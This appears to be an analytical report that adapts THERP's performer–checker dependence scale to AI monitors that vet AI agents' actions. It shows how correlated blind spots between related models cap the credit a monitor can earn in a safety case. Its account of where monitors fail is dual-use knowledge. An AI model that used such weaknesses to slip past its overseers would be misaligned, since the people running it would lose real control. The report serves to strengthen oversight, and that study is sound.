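# Dependence between performer and checker: THERP's scale and AI models that monitor AI models

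## Why a second check is worth less than it seems

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is a method for estimating how often people make mistakes in safety-critical work. Alan Swain and colleagues developed it at Sandia Laboratories in the United States, first for the assembly of nuclear weapons and then for nuclear power plants. When one person checks another's work, THERP rates how dependent the checker is on the person who did it, on a scale from zero to complete dependence. AI developers now use a similar arrangement, in which one model does the work and another monitors it for errors or harm, and the two models often have a lot in common.

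Suppose that a performer (the person or model that does the work) errs once in 100 tasks, and that a checker (the person or model that looks for errors in it) misses one error in 10. If the two fail independently, meaning that the checker is no more likely to miss this performer's errors than anyone else's, we can multiply these rates to get one uncaught error in every 1,000 tasks. If both learned the job from the same faulty manual, or the checker saw the performer's answer before forming a view, the true rate is higher. At worst, the checker misses every error and the rate stays at one in 100.

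This can happen even if the performer and checker have no contact. Suppose there are 100,000 tasks, and one in ten is hard. The performer errs on 8.2% of the hard tasks and 0.2% of the easy ones, which makes 820 errors plus 180, or one error per 100 tasks, as before. The checker misses 55% of the errors in hard tasks and 5% of those in easy ones. If an examiner planted errors evenly across all the tasks, the checker would miss one in 10, also as before. But the performer's errors are concentrated in the hard tasks, where the checker misses more. It misses 451 of the 820 and 9 of the 180, so 460 errors get through. Multiplying the two overall rates would predict 100.

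Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI models that write, defend and attack software, gives the general form. Let b(x) be the probability that the builder introduces a flaw in task x, and t(x) the probability that the tester misses it. If the two are independent on each single task, the rate of escaped flaws is the average of b(x) times t(x) over all tasks, and

escape rate = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

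Multiplying the two published error rates gives the first term but leaves out the second. In the example above, the second term is much larger, at 3.6 in 1,000 compared with 1 in 1,000 for the first.

The basic miss rate, k, is the probability that a checker misses an error when nothing links the checker to the performer. The conditional miss rate is the probability that the checker misses an error given that this particular performer made it. The credit factor is the number by which a check divides the rate of uncaught errors, which equals 1 divided by the conditional miss rate. In the opening example, k is 0.1 and the conditional miss rate is 0.46, so the credit factor is about 2.2. If the checker were independent of the performer, the two miss rates would be equal and the credit factor would be 10.

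Ghanem proposes to measure dependence directly, as the ratio of a checker's miss rate on the performer's own flaws to its miss rate on flaws that someone has seeded independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and in Ghanem's example the ratio is 4.6. A ratio below 1 is possible when the checker is strong where the performer is weak. Each ratio applies only to one pair, because a checker that is independent of one performer may be strongly correlated with another.

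AI researchers assume independence in current work, sometimes openly. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that runs a language model several times and relies on consensus among the answers. It assumes that calls with different random seeds err independently, so if each call errs with probability p, two calls both err with probability p². The paper bases this on the different seeds and sampling temperatures, and on an earlier study of reasoning tasks. Independence looks weak as a general assumption, because a new seed changes which of its likely answers a model gives, but not what the model has learned. Where the most likely answer is wrong, most of the answers will be wrong together.

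*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same arithmetic more carefully. A single safety technique that fails once in 100 times leaves a risk of one in 100. Ten techniques that each fail once in 10 times leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided that they fail independently and that harm requires all ten to fail at once. But if one shared weakness defeated all ten techniques once in 1,000 times, the risk would be about ten million times larger than that.

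### Where THERP comes from

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to do what a system needs from them, correctly and in time. Its basic measure is the human error probability, which is the number of errors of a given kind divided by the number of opportunities to make them. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) defines an error as an action outside the limits that the system can tolerate, and attaches no blame to it. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) gives the usual values for skilled actions as between one in 1,000 and one in 100, so the performer in the opening example is at the high end of that range.

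Boring traces the method to a Human Factors Society symposium in November 1962, where Swain presented an early version. A Sandia monograph followed in 1963, and for the rest of the decade Swain and his colleagues collected data on human performance, mainly to support the reliable assembly of nuclear weapons. In 1969 Swain discussed possible uses in nuclear power with Jens Rasmussen of the Risø laboratory in Denmark. The method's first large application in nuclear power was WASH-1400, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which assessed the accident risks of commercial nuclear plants in the United States. Swain and Henry Guttmann did its human reliability analysis.

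WASH-1400 printed only summaries of that analysis, and readers had trouble seeing how particular error probabilities were derived. The handbook was meant to supply the missing concepts, data and calculations. Swain (1978) reported in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* that he and Guttmann had been writing it for two years. They issued a draft for public comment in October 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island had drawn public attention to operator error. Minogue, head of research at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, dates the final version to August 1983 in *Research Information Letter No. 140*.

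The draft already distinguishes basic, conditional and joint human error probabilities. A basic probability applies to a task considered in isolation. A conditional probability applies to a task given success or failure on another task, and the two tasks are independent if it is the same either way. A joint probability covers error on all the tasks that must go right for some end result, and Swain and Guttmann call it the one of most interest in reliability work. For a performer and a checker, it is the rate of uncaught errors. The multiplication error is an example of the mistake they say inexperienced analysts make most often: ignoring the relationships among operators, including supervisors. They warn that estimates made this way are likely to be too optimistic.

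Most of the error probabilities in Swain and Guttmann's handbook are what they call derived data, which are either extrapolations from related measurements, some only marginally related, or their own best judgement. A typical entry is 0.01 with bounds of 0.002 and 0.02, and they put the chance that the real value lies outside such bounds at about one in ten. The handbook's models of human performance, which include its treatment of dependence, also rest on considerable extrapolation, and Swain and Guttmann ask readers to treat them as hypotheses for laboratories and plants to test.

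THERP's five-level treatment of dependence has nevertheless stayed in use. Dozens of methods for human reliability analysis have appeared since, but Boring (2015) observes in *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events* that in practice most of them still take dependence directly from THERP. He sums up the underlying idea as "error begets error".

### How an AI monitor works

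An AI agent is a language model that can take actions such as running commands, changing code, sending messages or making payments. A monitor is an AI model that checks another model's actions or outputs. In the designs that *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reviewed, the monitor receives the agent's whole trajectory, which includes its actions so far, the results its tools returned, and often the reasoning it wrote down along the way. The monitor usually returns a suspicion score, which the surrounding software compares with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the action stands, and if it is above, a human audits the action or the software blocks it.

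Which of the two happens depends on the purpose. In AI control, the study of how to oversee a model that may be pursuing aims of its own, the score usually determines what a human audits, since human attention is scarce. Zanolini's monitors determine whether an action runs at all. In his running example, an agent in an accounts department proposes to pay a supplier's invoice. The monitors compare the payment with records such as the invoice or the company's file on the supplier, and the payment is held until they return their verdicts.

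*E-valuator* (2025) also distinguishes between language models that act as judges, writing out a score after each step, and models trained specifically to predict whether a step is correct. Neither kind offers guarantees about the errors that result from using its scores to flag an agent's work. *E-valuator* aims to control false alarms, in which the monitor flags a run that would have succeeded. The credit a second check deserves depends instead on misses, in which the monitor fails to flag a run that will fail.

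Lowering the threshold makes a monitor catch more bad actions but also flag more harmless ones, so if the auditors can look at only 50 actions a day, that limits how low the threshold can go. A monitor's miss rate therefore applies only to a particular threshold and kind of work, and a developer who raises the threshold to reduce the auditors' workload also raises the miss rate. Counting every flagged bad action as caught, as the arithmetic here does, somewhat overstates the monitor's effectiveness, because the human auditor may still approve the action.

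A trusted monitor is a model, usually a weaker one, that its developer is confident would not deliberately let harm pass. An untrusted monitor is a model, usually a more capable one, for which the developer lacks that confidence. THERP as Swain and Guttmann wrote it does not cover deliberate failure, because their handbook is about people who mean to do the right thing. The discussion here is about unintentional error until the two kinds of monitor come up again.

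Related models can make the same mistakes without any intent to deceive. A monitor may be a copy of the agent, a model built from the same base model, or another company's model trained on much the same public text. Ghanem points out that the standards for independent verification of software define independence by organisation, requiring a separate team, management and funding. Two firms can meet all of these requirements and still license the same model, and so share its blind spots.

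### Credit in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the practice to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted it in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator set goals, and the operator had to argue that the plant met them. Other British industries followed, often after disasters of their own, and developers and researchers have recently begun to draft safety cases for general-purpose AI models.

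Giving a check credit in a safety case means accepting a lower rate of uncaught errors because the check exists. Suppose a developer must show that no more than one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is both harmful and uncaught, and that one in 100 of its actions is harmful. The monitor then needs a credit factor of 10. The developer plants many kinds of harmful actions in a test set, finds that the monitor misses one in 10, and uses the factor of 10 in the safety case. If the monitor's conditional miss rate on this agent's own harmful actions is 0.46, the real rate is 4.6 in 1,000 and the claim fails. Both rates in the safety case would be correct measurements, but the developer would have used the basic miss rate where the conditional one was required.

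The useful credit factor lies between 1 and 1/k. A cautious reviewer could choose 1, which gives monitors no credit at all. That choice is safe in the narrow sense, but it treats a monitor that stops half of all harmful actions as if it were absent, and it gives developers no reason to build a more independent one. Finding a better value requires either measurements on the particular pair or a defensible rule for pairs that nobody has measured. THERP offers such a rule for people.

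Habli and colleagues also report criticisms of safety cases. Critics say that robust evidence for their effectiveness is lacking, and the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 showed how preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Using a credit factor out of habit, without asking what the monitor and the agent share, would be an example of this.

### Earlier work on grading AI checkers

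Searches up to October 2026 found no published work that grades AI monitors on THERP's scale. This application of the scale is therefore the report's own, and it is not accepted practice in human reliability analysis or AI monitoring.

Some publications connect human reliability analysis with AI, but on topics other than dependence between AI models and their monitors. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) covers AI as a tool for estimating human error. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, consider how AI systems change the reliability of the people who work beside them. They also raise the possibility of treating an AI system more like a person than like software, which could let an analyst cover it under teamwork, but they add that this "seems like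 science fiction at the moment".

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) offers the nearest thing to a graded scale for AI monitors. It grades an AI auditor from 0 to 3 according to the components it shares with the system under audit, such as the model family, the alignment training data and the tools. It also grades, from 0 to 3, who controls the auditor and how far anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of these. An untrusted monitor that is the same model as the agent gets 0 for shared components, and a trusted weaker model gets at least 2.

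Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow their mathematics from a different part of reliability engineering, the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Applied to an auditor, it is the share of misses that the auditor and the audited party make for the same reason. Adding more of the same auditor therefore soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.5 between auditors, any number of them is worth at most two independent ones. In a worked case, they set the common share at 0.90 for an auditor of the same model family, and a conventional internal audit then finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They assumed the 0.90 for the calculation, and the result depends heavily on it.

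*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tests whether hand-written rules and language models that vet an agent's actions fail independently of each other. It too cites the beta factor as the established treatment of common-cause failure. THERP instead starts from the relation between one performer and one checker, and supplies values for the conditional miss rate when nobody has data on the pair. Swain and Guttmann chose those values with people in mind. Whether the values suit language models is a separate question from whether the form of the scale does.

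## THERP's five levels and the limit each sets on credit

If a plant had records of how often one person missed another's errors, Swain and Guttmann wanted the analyst to calculate the conditional miss rate from them instead of using the scale. Usually there were no such records. An analyst might know how often person A made errors at a task but not how well person B checked it. One option was to assume that B was about as accurate as A and then adjust for dependence. Without the adjustment, the rate of uncaught errors would be the square of A's error rate, which Swain and Guttmann call a "most unusual" state of affairs.

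The scale covers only positive dependence, in which an error by the performer makes a miss by the checker more likely. Negative dependence also occurs, for instance between rivals, but the THERP handbook describes it as rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a nuclear plant. The scale uses a single number for both direct dependence, in which one person's error changes the other's task, and common causes such as stress or a shared expectation, because the handbook treats separating them as of little use.

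### The equations

If k is the checker's basic miss rate, the conditional miss rate at each level is:

- zero dependence: k
- low dependence: (1 + 19k)/20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6k)/7
- high dependence: (1 + k)/2
- complete dependence: 1

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are cases of one formula:

conditional miss rate = a + (1 − a)k

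Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. It measures how far the conditional miss rate has moved from k toward 1. One way to read the formula is that the checker is bound to miss a fraction a of the performer's errors and misses the rest at its basic rate, k. With 100 errors, high dependence (a = 1/2) and a k of 0.1, the checker is bound to miss 50 errors and misses 5 of the other 50, so 55 get through.

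Dependence removes a fraction a of the checker's catches, which is one catch in 20 at low dependence. A checker with a k of 0.01 catches 99 errors in 100 when it is independent and about 94 at low dependence, so its misses rise from 1 to about 6.

Matching equations give the probability that the second task succeeds when the first one did. They have the same form, with the basic probability of success, n, in place of k, so low dependence gives (1 + 19n)/20. A checker's mistake on correct work would be a false alarm, so on this reading a dependent checker raises fewer of them. If an independent checker raises a false alarm on 10 correct pieces of work in 1,000 and misses 10 errors in 1,000, high dependence halves the false alarms to 5 but raises the misses to 505. Judging checkers only by their false alarms would therefore favor the dependent one.

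The table works out the miss rates for a fair checker and a good one, with the credit factor for each.

| Level | a | Miss rate, k = 0.1 | Credit | Miss rate, k = 0.01 | Credit | Highest possible credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 | no limit |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.145 | 6.9 | 0.060 | 16.8 | 20 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.229 | 4.4 | 0.151 | 6.6 | 7 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.505 | 2.0 | 2 |
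| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### The ceiling on credit

The last column follows from the formula. Because (1 − a)k cannot be negative, the conditional miss rate cannot be less than a, and the credit factor cannot exceed 1/a. A perfect checker, with a k of zero, would have a credit factor of exactly 1/a.

Improving a checker therefore raises the credit by a smaller factor when the checker is more dependent. Cutting k from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the credit by 10 at zero dependence, by 2.4 at low, by 1.5 at moderate and by less than 1.1 at high. The developer in the earlier safety case needed a credit factor of 10 from its monitor. No monitor can provide that at moderate dependence or above, however capable it is. At low dependence, the monitor needs a k of at most 1/19 (about 0.053), whereas 0.1 would be enough if the monitor and the agent were independent.

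All this assumes that a stays the same while k falls, and it may not. In the earlier example with hard and easy tasks, k was 0.1 and the conditional miss rate was 0.46, which makes a equal to 0.4 and puts the ceiling at 2.5. If the developer halves the checker's miss rate on both hard and easy tasks, the conditional miss rate drops to 0.23 and the credit factor rises to 4.3, above that ceiling, because a has dropped to 0.19. The ceiling holds if the improvement leaves the shared weakness unchanged, as when a checker gets better at catching everything except the errors that come from a manual it shares with the performer. A value of a measured with one checker is therefore a poor guide to the value for its successor.

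*Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* (Hamza, 2024) explains why THERP's developers kept *a* fixed. They judged that people who depend on each other behave substantially differently from people who work independently, so a person's skill when working alone is a poor guide to the conditional rate. That is plausible for a junior operator who will not question a supervisor, since reading instruments more accurately would not make the operator more willing to do so. It is less plausible where the two people find the same tasks hard.

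When three or more tasks follow one another, Swain and Guttmann treat each as dependent only on the one immediately before it. Two checkers in a row, each with a k of 0.01 and highly dependent on the person before, then get a combined credit factor of about 3.9, and five would get about 30. They concede that ignoring the earlier tasks is not entirely valid, but they thought a refinement pointless when the basic error rates were so uncertain. The rule gives far too much credit to checkers that share a weakness, because an error that gets past the first because of that weakness will probably get past the rest. Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculation, in which extra auditors soon stop helping, suits that case better.

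Dependence greatly weakens a check because it makes the checker more likely to miss an error when the performer makes one. Where every task must go right, dependence helps slightly, since errors tend to occur together and fewer attempts contain any error. Swain and Guttmann compare the two cases for three tasks with error rates of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. If all three must succeed, moving from low to high dependence lowers the overall failure rate from 0.06 to 0.055. If one success is enough, it raises the failure rate from about 0.00015 to about 0.013.

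### Where the values came from

WASH-1400 had used a different rule and had no level for low dependence. For moderate dependence, its analysts took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the joint error rates under zero and complete dependence. If performer and checker each fail once in 100 times, those joint rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and their geometric mean is 1 in 1,000. The checker's conditional miss rate is then 0.1, compared with 0.151 under the later equation. For high dependence, the analysts took the geometric mean of the moderate and complete rates.

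When writing the handbook, Swain and Guttmann considered a logarithmic scale that extends this idea. The analyst writes k as a power of ten and keeps three quarters of the exponent for low dependence, half for moderate and one quarter for high. With a k of 0.003, low dependence gives a conditional rate of 0.013, and two such tasks in succession both fail about 4 times in 100,000. They objected that rates this small would often lead analysts to underestimate human error.

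They had also tried dividing the distance from k to 1 into rough quarters, which gives conditional rates of about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 when k is small. For two tasks that each fail once in 100 times, going from zero to low dependence would then raise the joint failure rate about 25-fold. They thought that was far too large a jump between neighbouring levels.

| Scale, with k = 0.01 | Low | Moderate | High | Highest possible credit |
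|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.316 | no limit |
| Quarters | 0.258 | 0.505 | 0.753 | 4, 2 and 1.3 |
| Adopted | 0.060 | 0.151 | 0.505 | 20, 7 and 2 |

The limit on credit therefore results from the choice of scale. A checker that misses one error in a million when independent would get a credit factor of 1,000 at moderate dependence on the logarithmic scale, but gets 7 on the scale THERP uses.

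Swain and Guttmann aimed for points at about 5%, 15% and 50% of the distance from k to 1, because these gave believable answers for the usual range of work in nuclear plants. They put no level between high and complete, where a finer division would change the joint rate by at most a factor of two. They called the values interim and doubted that anyone would fully resolve the problem.

The smaller k, the checker's miss rate under independence, the larger the factor by which low dependence multiplies it. The factor is 1.45 when k is 0.1, 6 when k is 0.01 and 51 when k is 0.001. Swain and Guttmann welcomed this property of the equations because they distrusted very small estimates of human error. In one of their examples, three tasks have error rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. If the tasks were independent, all three would fail 1.5 times in 100 million, a rate Swain and Guttmann call unbelievably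 low for most human activities. With low dependence between the first two tasks and high dependence between the last two, the figure is about 3 in 100,000.

They worked backwards from joint rates that looked right to values of *a* that would produce them. Their sense of what looked right came from long experience and deserves some weight as expert judgement. But it would be circular to cite the plausible results as evidence for the values.

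In an appendix to the 1980 draft's chapter on dependence, R. G. Easterling of Sandia proposed an alternative approach, which was to calculate the probability of failing both tasks under each common condition, such as which operator is on duty, and average over the conditions. Ghanem's formula for escaped flaws uses the same kind of average. Easterling's approach explains where dependence comes from, which a single value of *a* does not, but it requires error rates under every condition, and an analyst who had those would have little need for a scale.

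The equations did not change between the draft and the final 1983 handbook. Hamza reports the same five equations and distances from the final version, and Yang and Park take theirs from its tenth chapter. Yang and Park write that the handbook recommended revising the values once data became available, but that analysts have applied them unchanged for more than four decades. They also write that the values had no empirical or theoretical basis. That is a little harsh, since the draft gives reasons for rejecting the alternatives, but those reasons include no measurements of dependence.

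### Does the scale cover the whole range?

Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, object that the five levels do not cover the full range of dependence that probability theory allows. The scale leaves out negative dependence, for example. An operator who has failed to start one pump may take more care over the next, and a checker may be best at catching the errors that the performer is most likely to make. THERP would rate such a checker as independent at best, which gives it too little credit.

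They also argue that complete dependence can be set too high. In their example, event A has a probability of 0.7 and event B a probability of 0.04. Even if B never happens without A, its probability given A is only 0.04 divided by 0.7, or 0.057. THERP's equation for low dependence already gives 0.088, and complete dependence gives 1. Bayes' law links the probability of B given A to that of A given B, and they prove that THERP's equations are consistent with it only if the two events are equally likely.

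This part of the objection depends on what k means. Herberger and Boring treat 0.04 as the overall probability of B, with any influence from A already included. In THERP, k is the probability of failing a task in isolation, and dependence can raise the overall rate above it. Herberger and Boring's proof also applies the equation in both directions, from A to B and from B to A, whereas Swain and Guttmann apply it only in the order in which people do the tasks. They knew that the order matters. With high dependence between two tasks whose error rates are 0.01 and 0.001, they get a joint rate of 0.005 if the more error-prone task comes first and 0.0005 if it comes second. So the contradiction arises when an analyst uses an overall rate where the equation needs the rate in isolation. For a checker, k should come from errors that have no connection with the performer, so a checker can have a low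 k and still miss many of the performer's own errors.

The gaps between the levels matter more for credit, especially the gap between zero and low dependence. A checker with a k of 0.001 has a credit factor of 1,000 at zero dependence and just under 20 at low dependence. If the true value of a were 0.01, the credit factor would be 91, but no level corresponds to that. An analyst who believes that dependence is slight must therefore choose between two answers that differ by a factor of about 50.

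Herberger and Boring propose levels based on repeated halving. Their high level lies halfway between independence and the greatest possible dependence, their intermediate level halfway between independence and the high level, and their low level halfway between independence and the intermediate level. Where the greatest possible miss rate is 1, a is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which limits credit to 2, 4 and 8. Their low level is therefore much stricter than THERP's and leaves an even wider gap between low dependence and independence. They offer no data for the halving either, so their values are no better founded than THERP's. They do add matching levels for negative dependence.

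### Estimating the conditional rate directly

An analyst does not have to use the levels. Swain and Guttmann show this with a calibration job that WASH-1400 had already analysed. A technician checks three setpoints, the values at which instruments trigger an action. The technician first sets up test equipment, and a mistake in the setup, such as choosing the wrong scale, will make all three setpoints wrong.

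They put the chance of a faulty setup at 1 in 100. The first setpoint then appears to need adjusting, and the technician adjusts it without a second thought. When the second also appears to need adjusting, they estimate that the technician becomes suspicious nine times in ten, rechecks the equipment and finds the mistake. A technician who is not suspicious by then will adjust the third as well. The probability that all three end up wrong is

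0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. If the three setpoints went wrong independently, each with a probability of 1 in 100, the answer would be 1 in a million.

Only the 0.1 at the second setpoint offers any protection here. It lies between the conditional rates for low and moderate dependence at a k of 0.01, which are 0.060 and 0.151. Swain and Guttmann estimated it directly instead of taking it from the scale, because they judged that the dependence model did not adequately cover how a second odd reading alerts someone to a mistake in the first step. This follows their general advice to use whichever estimate the analyst has most confidence in.

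They then repeated the analysis in more detail, assuming that half of the faulty setups produce a small miscalibration and half a large one. Small adjustments are routine, so the technician behaves as before. A large one is surprising, so the technician lets it pass at the first setpoint only one time in ten, and then lets a second pass only one time in 100. All three setpoints end up wrong about 5 times in 10,000, half the earlier figure, and small miscalibrations account for 99% of those cases. A developer could do the same for an AI monitor by splitting harmful actions into conspicuous and ordinary-looking ones and estimating a miss rate for each. These probabilities are also judgements, but they are easier to challenge than the choice of a level because each concerns a specific, observable event.

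### Estimating a from experiments

Yang and Park turn the general formula round to obtain a from data:

a = (observed conditional rate − k)/(1 − k)

If the observed rate is below k, a is set to zero, which again rules out negative dependence. The formula works for any performer and checker whose two rates have been measured, including an AI agent and its monitor.

Yang and Park's data come from Idaho National Laboratory's Simplified Human Error Experimental Program, which supplements studies in full-scale control rooms with simplified simulators and student operators. The students raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. Professional operators also took part in the program, but they made too few errors on the simple simulator to be useful. Yang and Park picked 11 important actions in the startup procedure and looked at how often a student who failed one also failed a later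 one.

They print results for eight pairs of actions as examples. The estimates of a are about 20%, 25%, 33%, 50%, 53%, 53%, 100% and 100%, all above THERP's value for moderate dependence. Taken at face value, they would limit the credit for a check to between 1 and 5 and would suggest that low dependence is rare.

The numbers behind them are too small for that. Each pair has only 12 to 16 trials. One student failed both actions in six of the eight pairs, and two students did in the remaining pairs. One of the estimates of 100% comes from a single student who failed the first action and then the second. The estimate of 20% comes from five students who failed the first action, one of whom also failed the second. A standard 95% confidence interval for one in five runs from 0.5% to 72%. The examples also include only pairs in which at least one student failed both actions, and a pair with no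 joint failure would have given an a of zero.

The choice of k probably pushes the estimates up further. Yang and Park set it at 0.001, the standard value for an action in SPAR-H, a later method of human reliability analysis. They could not take k from their own data, because they assumed that earlier errors had already affected every action in the experiment. But the students failed the first action of each pair in 6% to 33% of trials, so a basic rate of one in 1,000 is hard to believe. With k that low, almost all of the students' ordinary errors count as dependence. The paper reports enough data to estimate the effect for one pair. The students failed the second action in a third of all trials, and in 53% of the trials in which they had failed the first. With a k of one third, a is 30% instead of 53%. If dependence is positive, the true k lies between 0.001 and one third, and the true a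 between 30% and 53%.

The counts for the same pair are also slightly inconsistent. The table gives 15 trials and a failure rate of exactly 0.25 for the first action, which would mean 3.75 failures. The two rates evidently come from different numbers of trials, although the formula assumes a single number. The effect is small here, since two failures out of four would give 50% instead of 53%.

Yang and Park then tested whether six features of a pair predict its degree of dependence. Four were statistically significant: whether the two actions shared an area of the display, a cognitive activity, a task type, and an error type. Sharing an area of the display went with higher dependence, as expected, but sharing a cognitive activity went with lower dependence. Yang and Park suggest that a diagnosis and the action that follows from it may be phases of one task, so that an error in the first carries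 over into the second. An analyst who only counted similarities would choose the wrong level for such a pair.

The six features together explain only 36.5% of the variation in a. The fitted equation predicts an a of 37% for a pair that differs in all six, more than twice THERP's moderate level. It seems unlikely that two actions with so little in common are that dependent, and the low k may partly explain the high prediction. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and list the assumed k and the small number of pairs among its limitations.

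Even with better numbers, these results would concern one person's successive actions, because no student checked another's work. Placing a checker on THERP's scale by experiment would require collecting a performer's errors and counting how many the checker misses. By the usual formula for sample size, a test needs about 70 such errors to have an 80% chance of telling low from moderate dependence at a k of 0.01. The pairs in Yang and Park's table had between one and five errors each.

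## How THERP and its successors grade a second person's check

An analyst who has no data on a performer and a checker has to choose one of THERP's five levels of dependence from the circumstances of the work. Swain and Guttmann say they have no set rules for telling low, moderate and high dependence apart, but they offer guidelines. Dependence is higher when two tasks are closer in time and space or more closely related in function, and when two people are more alike in status, training and responsibility. An analyst who cannot decide between two levels should take the higher one.

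Whether two functions count as related depends on how the operator sees them. In some plants a pair of valves serves a single purpose, and the operator normally works their two switches together. Someone who forgets one switch will almost certainly forget the other, so dependence is complete for forgetting. If one switch turns clockwise and the other counterclockwise, dependence is probably not complete for turning a switch the wrong way. A checker may likewise be nearly independent of the performer for one kind of error and heavily dependent for another.

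Swain and Guttmann give people little or no credit for checking their own work. They consider complete dependence between two people unusual, and zero dependence even more unusual. Much depends on how far the checker trusts the performer. Suppose a supervisor tells an operator to reopen a valve, which the operator forgets to do about once in 1,000 times. Supervisors seldom check such a simple instruction, and Swain and Guttmann estimate that the supervisor will wrongly believe the job done in 90% of the cases where the operator forgets. The rate of uncaught errors is then 0.0009, which they round up to 0.001, so the supervisor gets no credit. They use the same 90% for maintenance workers, who are 50 times more likely to forget a valve. They call the remaining chance of error negligible if the supervisor asks about that particular valve, although elsewhere they mention operators who wrongly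 remember having done the job.

Shared evidence also raises dependence. Swain and Guttmann include a checklist for evaluating plant procedures that requires the second person to look at the valves themselves, not just at log entries and tags. A log entry records what the performer believed, so a checker who relies on it repeats any mistake in it. According to the notes on the checklist, up to three quarters of undetected misalignments arise when workers return equipment to service, which is when independent physical checks are less common.

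SPAR-H, a simpler method the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2005, keeps THERP's five levels and reduces the circumstances to four. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) lists them as whether the same person or crew does both tasks, whether the tasks are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether any new cues appear in between.

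### The tax return

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels with a person preparing a tax return. The person first takes a year's records to a tax preparation firm. If the records contain a wrong but believable expense, the firm has no way to catch it. Dependence is complete, even though the checker is a different person and a professional, because everything the firm knows about the expenses comes from the customer.

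If the customer also prepares a return separately, Swain and Guttmann assume zero dependence between the customer's and the firm's errors of arithmetic and interpretation. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic but looks optimistic for interpretation, because an ambiguous instruction that misleads the customer may mislead the firm in the same way.

Now suppose that the person works alone and checks the return immediately. Adding up each column from top to bottom again is highly dependent on the first attempt. Adding from bottom to top reduces the dependence to low. Some dependence remains because the person may have written a 3 that looks like an 8, and someone who read it as an 8 on the way down will probably do so again on the way up.

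The person could instead wait 24 hours and repeat the work without looking at the previous day's figures. By then the person will probably have forgotten the calculations, so Swain and Guttmann assume zero dependence for arithmetic. But someone who misread an ambiguous instruction once is likely to misread it again, perhaps because of some predisposition. For such errors, Swain and Guttmann assume high or complete dependence however long the person waits.

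Delaying the check therefore catches more slips but no more misreadings. Suppose that a long return contains 100 errors, 80 of them arithmetic slips and 20 misreadings, and that the checker's basic miss rate is 0.1 for both. An immediate check done the same way is highly dependent for both kinds and misses 55 errors. A check the next day misses only 8 slips, but it misses 11 misreadings if dependence is high and all 20 if dependence is complete. The credit factor rises from 1.8 to between 3.6 and 5.3, but most of the remaining errors are misreadings, which waiting another day would not help to catch.

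Whaley and Kelly (2012) draw the same distinction in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*. An operator who misunderstands the situation is more likely to make another error, because each later action follows from the same misunderstanding, while one who understands it but presses the wrong button is no more likely to err afterwards. Whaley and Kelly base this on psychological research into how people make sense of events. People fit new information into the picture they already have and may explain away what does not fit.

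Long gaps and different crews do not guarantee independence, because a shared organisational culture can lead both crews to the same misunderstanding. Whaley and Kelly argue that the best way to break dependence is information good enough to change the person's mind, whatever its source. They also suggest that a shift change or even a restroom break can help. This fits less well with the rest of their argument, because a break may interrupt a train of thought but gives the person no new reason to doubt a wrong conclusion.

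An AI monitor with no memory of the agent's work resembles the person who waited a day. If both models tend to misread the same instruction, the monitor's lack of memory will not keep it from making the same mistake as the agent.

### How often a checker misses an error

Besides the five levels, Swain and Guttmann give direct estimates of how often a checker in a nuclear plant fails to notice someone else's error. The table shows the estimates from the 1980 draft and the credit factor each implies.

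| Kind of check | Miss rate | Bounds | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 10 |
| Routine check without written materials | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.9 | 5 |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor checking a novice | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 20 |
| Hands-on check that involves measurements | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.5 | 100 |
| Check by the person who reads out the instructions in a two-person team | 0.5 | none given | 2 |
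| Second checker on a routine task | 0.5 | none given | 2 |

The upper bound for hands-on checks is 50 times the estimate and may be a misprint for 0.05. The other bounds are also wide. For example, a routine check with a checklist could have a credit factor anywhere from 2 to 20.

The figure of 0.10 comes from WASH-1400, and Swain and Guttmann kept it because they found no data that justified a change. They doubled it for checks without written materials, where oversights are especially likely, and halved it for one-off checks, where the break in routine makes the checker more alert. Their evidence was their own experience in weapons production and several studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of the defects present. At a miss rate of 0.10, an ordinary plant checker would do as well as the best of these inspectors. Swain and Guttmann justified this by arguing that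 checking in a plant is usually less passive than factory inspection and that the checker knows better what to look for.

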